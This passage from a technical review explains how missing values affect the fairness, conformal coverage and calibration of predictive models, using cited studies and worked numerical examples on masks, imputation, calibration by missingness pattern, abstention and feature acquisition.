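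The fairness limit does not cause this loss, since both models treat the groups equally. The theorem applies only when a question has a fixed set of answers and the missing value is filled with one of them. Adding a separate "missing" category avoids the loss, as in the earlier smoking example.

Feng and colleagues propose four ways to keep the mask while using existing fairness methods:

1. **Missing indicators.** Fill with zero and append the mask.
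2. **Adaptive weights.** Also add products of indicators and observed inputs, so that a linear model can change its weight on one input when another is missing. In the running example, the model can learn x1 + x2 + 0.8 · M2 · x1, which is the Bayes predictor, so its errors are 0.036 and 0.144.
3. **Clusters of patterns.** Group similar missingness patterns and train a separate fair model for each cluster. Every cluster must have enough cases and a balanced mix of the groups.
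4. **FairMissBag.** Draw many random samples of the training data, keeping the number of cases in each combination of group and outcome. Add indicators, impute each sample separately and train a fair model on it. Then pick one of the models at random for each prediction, or average their scores. If every model keeps its equalized-odds gap below a limit, so does the random choice among them.

They tested the first three with logistic regression. On COMPAS and an updated version of Adult, keeping the mask made little difference when they deleted values under MCAR or MAR. Under MNAR, indicators and adaptive weights were clearly better than plain imputation, mostly in accuracy. Clustering usually found only one cluster there, so it had no separate groups to adapt to.

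HSLS has naturally missing values, such as the second caregiver's education, which is missing for 51.0% of the underrepresented students and 35.5% of the others. With one fairness method, all three ways of keeping the mask improved predictions of mathematics scores. With another, indicators helped only marginally, and adaptive weights gave the highest accuracy but a wider gap. FairMissBag, tested with random forests, also improved both accuracy and fairness in some combinations, but in others it improved one and worsened the other. Simple indicators often did about as well as the more elaborate methods.

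### Deleting incomplete rows

Software for fairness research has often avoided the problem by dropping every row with a missing value. Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fairness and Missing Values* that two popular libraries did this by default. In three datasets, they measured the difference between groups in how often each had the favorable outcome, and compared that difference between complete and incomplete rows.

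| Outcome and groups | Gap in complete rows | Gap in incomplete rows |
|---|---|---|
| High income, White people and others | 0.104 | 0.036 |
| High income, men and women | 0.199 | 0.112 |
| No reoffending, White people and others | 0.092 | 0.072 |
| No reoffending, women and men | 0.119 | 0.024 |
| Surviving the *Titanic*, first class and others | 0.312 | 0.272 |
| Surviving the *Titanic*, women and men | 0.546 | 0.473 |

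The gap was smaller among the incomplete rows in all six comparisons, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues concluded that these rows are "fairer". Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025) object in *Still More Shades of Null* that fairness is a property of decisions, not rows. They interpret the same numbers as evidence that deleting incomplete rows can make a model less fair.

The results of the 2019 study support that reading only weakly. Decision trees trained on all rows had a smaller selection gap than trees trained on complete rows in four of the six comparisons, but only by 0.0005 to 0.013. In the other two, the trees trained on complete rows had the smaller gap, by 0.003 and 0.022. Trees trained only on incomplete rows had smaller gaps, partly because they had learned little. Their accuracy on the reoffending data was 55%, the same as predicting "no reoffending" for everyone.

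The case for keeping rows with missing values is stronger for accuracy than for fairness. Across six types of model, filling in the mean or the most common category was generally more accurate than deleting those rows, but higher accuracy often came with a wider gap between groups.

Deletion can also distort a fairness audit. In *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data*, Zhang and Long warn that complete cases may be distributed differently from the whole population. A model could therefore look fair on complete cases but be unfair to everyone else. In the running example, an audit of complete cases would find that the complete-data model makes no errors in either group.

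### A fair imputer doesn't ensure a fair model

Zhang and Long, in *Fairness in Missing Data Imputation*, tested imputers on three common datasets and found widespread differences in how well the imputers restored different groups' values. Arif Khan and colleagues tested whether reducing these differences makes later predictions fairer. Their benchmark of 29,736 pipelines combined 15 ways of handling missing values with six types of model, including two neural networks. They used seven datasets from areas such as lending, hiring and health, and added missing values in patterns meant to resemble real ones, such as higher missing rates for disadvantaged groups under MAR where the data allowed it.

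The fairness of the imputer was a poor guide to the fairness of the model. On a German credit dataset, five imputation methods distorted the groups' data to very different degrees and did not all favor the same group, but all five led to a gap in true positive rates of about 0.02. On a diabetes dataset, four methods treated the groups almost equally, but the gaps in the resulting models ranged from 0.04 to 0.12.

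When values went missing in the same way in training and testing, the gap depended mostly on the data and the model. Models trained after imputation had about the same gap as a model trained on the original complete data, whether that gap was close to 0 or as large as 0.2. The main exception was BoostClean, which chooses repairs while it trains the model. It reduced the gap from 0.1 to nearly 0 on an income dataset, but its F1 score there was 0.08 lower than that of other methods. On two other datasets, it slightly widened the gap.

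Arif Khan and colleagues advise against deleting rows with missing values, which was generally the worst method for accuracy. But deletion narrowed the fairness gap on a bank-marketing dataset under MAR and MNAR. They explain that people from disadvantaged groups had withheld information that could hurt their chances, so dropping their rows could make the model fairer.

The gaps became unpredictable when the missing rate or mechanism changed after training. With missForest, for example, the gap after MCAR training was wider when the training and test rates differed, but after MAR training it was wider when they matched. Much of this variation may be noise, because the diabetes dataset has only 952 people and each true positive rate is calculated only from those in one group with a positive outcome. Even so, a developer can't assume that a gap measured before deployment will stay the same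 afterward.

### The dispute over blanks as evidence

Feng and colleagues' results support giving the model the mask, but the evidence from the MIMIC-III study is mixed. Adding indicators to MICE raised overall AUROC from 0.736 to 0.785. When the imputation also used group membership, the version with indicators had the smallest gap between Black and other patients of all the strategies tested, but the largest between publicly and privately insured patients.

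One objection is that a blank can stand in for group membership. In the running example, 80% of the people with a missing X2 belong to group B. Suppose that 10% of group A and 20% of group B have a disease, and that a blank is unrelated to the disease within each group. A model that receives only the mask predicts a risk of 18% for people with a blank and 14% for the rest. Someone in group A with a blank gets a higher estimate only because most people with blanks belong to group B. Arif Khan and colleagues give the example of job applicants with disabilities who leave a question about disability unanswered, so the blank itself marks a disadvantage.

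Defenders of the mask can reply that leaving out the indicators doesn't reliably solve this. After constant filling, a flexible model can often recognize the filled value and learn the same thing from it as from an indicator. Realistic fills hide the blanks better but can reduce accuracy, as Feng and colleagues' theorem describes. Group B also has the most to gain from a mask that acts as a switch. In the running example, the mask lets a model reduce group B's error from 0.40 to 0.144 without treating a blank as evidence.

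Another objection concerns people who couldn't get a test. In the hospital example from the section on missingness shift, doctors tested 500 of 1,000 patients and skipped the other 500, who seemed healthy. Of those skipped, 2% were ill. We can add a minority group of 200 patients, 11% of whom are ill. Half of the 200 have no result because the test wasn't available, and 11% of that half are ill too.

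| Prediction for patients without a result | Majority (true risk 2%) | Minority (true risk 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mask ignored | 11% | 11% |
| Mask used | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Mask and reason for the blank used | 2% | 11% |

Using the mask lowers the average squared error added by wrong risk estimates from 0.0068 to 0.0011 across these 600 patients. But for the minority, this error rises from 0 to 0.0056, because the model now treats their lack of access as a sign of good health. The hospital would expect three or four of these 100 patients to be ill, when 11 are.

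Giving the model group membership as well as the mask would also produce the results in the last row of the table. But the law may forbid this, and it would fail for minority patients whom doctors had not tested because they seemed healthy. Recording why each result is missing avoids both problems, provided that staff record the reason correctly. The model would still assign an 11% risk to each of the 100 patients, and only the test could show which of them are ill.

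## Whether stated uncertainty stays correct

Many models give a range with each prediction, or a probability instead of a yes or no. Imputation can make both too confident, because the model treats filled-in values as if they had been measured.

Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the running example gives Y = X1 + X2 + noise. For a patient with x1 = 2 and a measured x2 of 1.6, the best prediction is 3.6, and the outcome varies around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. For a patient with x1 = 2 and no X2, conditional-mean imputation fills in 1.6, so the model receives the same numbers and again predicts 3.6. This is still the best prediction, but the outcome now varies with a standard deviation of √(0.36 + 0.09), or 0.67. A model that receives only the filled values can predict the average correctly here, but it can't easily distinguish the second patient, who needs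 a wider range, from the first.

### Ranges built from past errors

Split conformal prediction adds ranges to the predictions of any model, including a neural network. For ranges that should contain 90% of outcomes, it works as follows:

1. Train the model on part of the data and set aside n other cases for calibration.
2. Measure the size of the model's error on each calibration case, and sort these errors from smallest to largest.
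3. Take the error at position 0.9 · (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Add this number to each new prediction and subtract it to get the two ends of the range.

With 99 calibration cases, step 3 picks the 90th smallest error. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among them, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th. This holds for any model and any data distribution, as long as the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

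Suppose X2 is missing by chance for 20% of patients, and the model fills in the conditional mean. With many calibration cases, the method gives every patient a range of plus or minus 0.625.

| Patients | Standard deviation of the error | Share of outcomes within ±0.625 | Half-width needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (80%) | 0.30 | 96% | 0.49 |
| X2 missing (20%) | 0.67 | 65% | 1.10 |
| All | – | 90% | 0.615 on average |

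The promise of 90% holds overall, which statisticians call marginal coverage. But more than a third of the patients without X2 have outcomes outside their range. Mask-conditional coverage is the stricter requirement that

P(Y is in the range | M = m) ≥ 0.9 for every missingness pattern m.

In this example, meeting it would even make the ranges slightly shorter on average.

### Why only the average survives imputation

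*Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2023) proved that marginal coverage still holds after imputation. If the imputer treats all cases alike, the filled cases are still exchangeable, whether the gaps are MCAR, MAR or MNAR. A poor imputer produces larger errors on the calibration cases too, so the ranges become wider. The guarantee fails if the pattern of missing inputs changes after calibration.

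One improvement is to let the width vary, as conformalized quantile regression does. A network estimates the 5th and 95th percentiles of the outcome, and calibration then moves both limits by the same amount for everyone. Zaffran and colleagues also gave the network the mask, but in simulations with ten inputs, the ranges still hardly widened as more inputs went missing, and coverage fell. More training data helped, because a learner with limited data has too few examples of most patterns of missing inputs. With unlimited data, a flexible enough learner gets the coverage right for every pattern, a result that extends Le Morvan and colleagues' theorem from averages to percentiles.

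### Giving the calibration cases the same gaps

Zaffran and colleagues' solution is to hide values in the calibration cases so that they resemble the new case. They have two versions.

Exact masking uses only calibration cases that have every input the new case has. It hides their extra inputs so that all the cases have the same mask, then calibrates as usual. In the running example, every calibration case qualifies when the patient is missing X2, and the range becomes ±1.10. For a complete patient, only complete cases qualify, and the range is ±0.49.

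Patients with the fewest missing values have the least calibration data. With ten inputs, each independently missing 20% of the time, only about 11% of calibration cases are complete, or 27 out of 250. If each input is missing half the time, about 0.1% are complete.

Nested masking keeps every calibration case and adds the new patient's gaps to each one. Some calibration cases then have more gaps than the new patient, so the method temporarily gives the patient those gaps as well, predicts again and builds a range from that case's error. The final limits are percentiles of the lower and upper ends of these ranges. For the complete patient with x1 = 2 and x2 = 1.6, a fifth of the errors come from cases without X2, and the final range is safe but wider than necessary, at ±0.625 instead of ±0.49.

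Both guarantees assume that gaps are MCAR and that the mask has no link to the outcome once all the inputs are known. The proof for the nested version also requires a small technical change to the method and assumes that extra gaps never narrow the spread of likely outcomes. This last assumption can fail for individual patients. Zaffran, Josse and colleagues (2024) gave an example in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates*, where the outcome is X plus X times random noise. If X and the noise are both standard normal, the outcome has a variance of 4 for a patient with x = 2, but only 2 for a patient whose X is missing. They also proved that extra gaps can't reduce the variance on average over patients when the other two assumptions hold.

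In *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data*, Kong, Liu and Yang (2026) compared these methods with their own localized version, which also adjusts the range using the errors of similar cases. The table shows their simulation with three inputs, each missing 20% of the time. Each cell gives coverage and average width.

| Method | All cases | Complete cases | First two inputs missing |
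|---|---|---|---|
| Same width for everyone | 89.4%, 4.2 | 94.4%, 4.2 | 65.2%, 4.2 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 89.8%, 4.3 | 94.0%, 4.3 | 65.9%, 4.3 |
| Exact masking | 90.0%, 4.4 | 89.4%, 3.8 | 90.0%, 7.4 |
| Nested masking | 98.7%, 6.9 | 98.4%, 6.0 | 99.6%, 11.3 |
| Localized | 89.9%, 4.3 | 89.5%, 3.6 | 90.6%, 7.6 |

Exact masking corrects the coverage without making the ranges much wider on average. Nested masking uses all the data, but its ranges are much wider. Kong and colleagues' theorems also assume MCAR, though their method kept its coverage in simulations with MAR and MNAR gaps.

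Zaffran and colleagues (2023) also tested the masking methods on real data. On six public datasets with 20% of the numerical values deleted at random, both versions reached 90% coverage even for the worst-covered pattern. Ordinary conformalized quantile regression fell far below that on three of the datasets. They then predicted the platelet levels of 28,855 trauma patients from seven inputs, with 7% of values missing naturally. Masking brought the coverage for each pattern closer to 90% and shortened the ranges. The ordinary method covered the complete cases too rarely here, so incomplete cases aren't always the ones at risk. The comparison left out seven patterns with 200 or fewer patients each, which are the hardest to calibrate.

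### The cost of a promise for every pattern

A developer who doesn't trust the MCAR assumption could calibrate each pattern separately, using only calibration cases that already have that pattern. This works for any missingness mechanism that stays the same. However, by the formula in step 3, each pattern needs at least 9 calibration cases of its own for a 90% range and at least 19 for a 95% range, or the range is infinitely wide.

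No cleverer method can escape this problem without further assumptions. Zaffran and colleagues' 2024 paper considers any method that promises coverage of 1 − α for every pattern, whatever the distribution of the data. For pattern m, the probability that it gives an infinitely wide range is at least

1 − α − P(M = m) · √(n + 1),

where n is now the number of cases in the whole dataset. With 9,999 cases and a pattern that occurs once in a thousand, this is 0.9 − 0.001 × 100 = 0.8. A dataset with about ten examples of a pattern looks much the same whether its outcomes are ordinary or occasionally enormous, and the method has to keep its promise either way.

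Masked calibration cases can stand in for the rare pattern if gaps are unrelated to the inputs and the mask has no separate link to the outcome. If only the first assumption holds, the outcome could still depend on the mask, as in the first section's coin-flip example. If only the second holds, the hidden values could be extreme. In simulations, a more flexible form of nested masking kept its coverage under five MAR and eleven MNAR mechanisms. It lost coverage when the outcome depended on the mask, unless the imputation was accurate enough.

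Separate calibration is more practical when whole sources go missing, because there are fewer patterns of missing data. *Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities* (Azizi, 2026) tests it on tasks that combine sources such as tables, text and images. Calibrating on cases with the same sources removed recovered up to 19.5 percentage points of coverage. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) builds separate calibration into a neural network trained with sources dropped at random. The network maintained its target coverage for every combination of sources on three real benchmarks, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

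### Gaps that aren't random

*Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2026) extends masking to MAR and MNAR missing values. The method fills in the calibration cases with random draws, as in multiple imputation, and then hides whatever values the new patient lacks. This makes every calibration case usable, but the cases may still differ from real patients with the same pattern of missing values. The method therefore weights each case by how common its observed values and outcome are among patients with that pattern, relative to the filled-in calibration data. If half the patients with the pattern have a high x1 but only a quarter of the calibration cases do, and nothing else differs, the cases with a high x1 get a weight of 2 and the others get 0.67.

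With the correct weights, coverage holds for every pattern under any mechanism. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the correct weights already contain information about the rare pattern. In practice a classifier has to estimate the weights, and the guarantee weakens as the estimates get worse.

In a simulation with ten inputs and half the values missing, masking with weights gave ranges about 30% narrower than nested masking did. Exact masking couldn't produce useful ranges for some patterns of missing values. On a dataset of concrete strengths, the weighted ranges were 10% to 12% narrower than the nested ones. The weights may matter less than the masking. Ordinary imputation followed by conformal prediction covered 61.8% of outcomes for the worst pattern, while masking without weights covered about 89%.

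With 100 inputs, the weighted version's coverage fell slightly short, at about 88%. A variant that keeps or discards calibration cases at random, according to their weights, reached 91%. But the average width of its ranges only rose from 27.9 to 28.4 between the easiest and hardest groups of patterns, while the ideal width rose from about 19 to 25. The ranges reflected the overall error accurately but did little to show which patients had the least certain predictions.

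Fan, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imputation*, avoid imputation altogether. They train boosted trees that accept blanks, and describe each case by the output of every tree together with the mask. A second model uses this description to set the width of the range. Depending on its design, the method can guarantee coverage in three ways:

- whenever one particular input is missing, whatever else is missing;
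- for each pattern that occurs in the calibration data;
- approximately for every pattern, with an error that depends on the amount of data and on how well the trees and the mask together identify the pattern.

None of these requires MCAR, although the approximate guarantee needs several technical conditions. On the concrete data, this was the only method whose coverage almost never fell short under all three kinds of missingness, but its ranges were wider. It also predicted length of stay from intensive-care records with 300 inputs, where its ranges were the narrowest of the methods that gave usable results. Coverage there fell short of 90% by less than half a percentage point, averaged over the 50 patterns in the test data. The patterns with coverage below 85% appeared in the calibration data only 1.6 times on average. Keeping the mask but replacing the tree outputs with imputed values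 raised the average shortfall to 4.9 points at about the same width.

### Coverage across protected groups

"Fair" in the title of Kong and colleagues' paper refers to missingness patterns, not to groups such as women or ethnic minorities. Fairness across patterns affects fairness across groups when one group has more missing values. Suppose group A is twice as large as group B, and X2 is missing for 10% of A and 40% of B, or 20% overall. The constant range of ±0.625 then covers 93% of outcomes in A and 84% in B. Correct coverage for each pattern would remove this difference, but only because the groups in this example don't otherwise differ.

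*A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that directly controls the coverage gap between sensitive groups, assuming exchangeability. The method controlled these gaps in the paper's experiments on tabular and graph data. A developer who wants coverage for every combination of group and missingness pattern could also calibrate each combination separately, but two groups would double the number of calibration sets to fill.

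Equal coverage doesn't give everyone equally useful ranges. With correct coverage for each pattern, the average half-width would be 0.55 in group A and 0.74 in group B. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) cites randomized trials in which equalizing coverage led to unequal results between groups when people used the predictions to make decisions. It also describes an alternative, equalizing the size of the prediction sets, which are the lists of possible answers that conformal methods give for classification.

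### Confidence after an input disappears

Classifiers usually express uncertainty as a probability. These probabilities are calibrated if, for example, the outcome occurs in 70% of the cases with a forecast of 70%. Losing an input should make a calibrated classifier less confident on average, or leave its confidence unchanged.

*Calibrating Multimodal Learning* (2023) reports that existing neural networks that combine several data sources usually become more confident when one source is removed. It proposes a training penalty that applies whenever confidence rises after a removal. This penalty may be too strict in some cases. If a patient's symptoms point to a disease but a test contradicts them, a good model should become more confident when the test result is removed.

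Another option is to correct the probabilities after training. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's class scores by the same number. This can reduce overconfidence, but it can't change which class scores highest, so it wouldn't stop a network from labeling partly blacked-out photographs as mazes. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) tests MCal, a correction designed for removed inputs, which reduced such distortions more than temperature scaling did. It also reports that built-in support for missing values can make the distortion worse, as it did with XGBoost on two medical datasets.

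A method can do well on average but worse on particular patterns of missing inputs. *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works* (2025) compared ways of fitting logistic models to simulated data with values missing not at random (MNAR). Fitting a separate model for each pattern was the only approach whose errors in classification, probabilities and calibration all seemed to approach zero as the data grew. With 50,000 cases, filling in the mean and adding the mask was worse at classification by 0.02 on average, but by 0.05 in two of the patterns.

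Averaging predictions over the possible values of a missing input should also give calibrated probabilities if the imputer's distribution is right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that it remains unclear whether imputers' distributions are calibrated, especially across MCAR, MAR and MNAR gaps.

### Declining to predict

A model can also abstain and leave the case to a person. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes the classic approach, Chow's rule, under which a classifier answers only if its confidence is high enough. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as an abstention, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

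Abstaining improves accuracy but leaves some cases unanswered. In the running example, if the model abstains whenever X2 is missing, it answers 80% of cases and its mean squared error falls from 0.162 to 0.09. But it would abstain on 40% of group B and only 10% of group A.

Chow's rule also depends on calibrated confidence. A network that becomes more confident when an image is missing will abstain less often when it should abstain more. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes abstaining because a mistake is likely from abstaining because a case is unlike the training data. A missingness pattern that never occurred in training is a reason to abstain of the second kind, even if the model's confidence is high.

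### Getting the missing value

If a patient is still in the hospital, staff may be able to run the missing test, but a wide range alone is not a good reason to do so. Suppose doctors treat patients whose outcome Y would be above zero, and X2 is missing for two patients. The first has x1 = 2 and a prediction of 3.6, and the second has x1 = 0.2 and a prediction of 0.36. Both predictions have a range of ±1.10. Testing the first patient would almost never change the decision. For the second, there is a 30% chance that treatment is wrong, and knowing X2 would reduce the chance of a wrong decision to about 13%.

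*Adaptive imputation of missing values for incomplete pattern classification* (2016) describes an older method based on similar reasoning. The method first classifies a case from the available values, and imputes the missing ones only if the result is ambiguous.

When several inputs are missing, the widths of Kong and colleagues' ranges give a rough guide to which to collect. For predictions of foreign investment in Chinese provinces from three inputs, the average width was 3.0 with complete records, 3.2 without court income and 5.5 without the amount of foreign capital used. Moayedikia's network outputs how much evidence each source contributed, as a cue for what to collect. But an absent source contributes no evidence, so these scores alone can't show which of two absent sources would be more useful.

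Research on active feature acquisition treats the choice of inputs as a sequence of decisions, each weighing a better prediction against the cost of another input. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani, 2025) covers cost-aware decision trees, methods that plan with a learned model of the data, and methods that learn by trial and error on simulated cases. Planning ahead matters when inputs are useful only in combination. If a disease depends on whether two test results match, neither result may help alone, so a method that looks one step ahead would select neither test. *AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for comparing acquisition methods.

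Acquiring inputs also changes which ones are missing. If the hospital starts testing only patients near the treatment threshold, the patients who still lack X2 no longer resemble those who lacked it in the calibration data, and the developer has to recalibrate the ranges.
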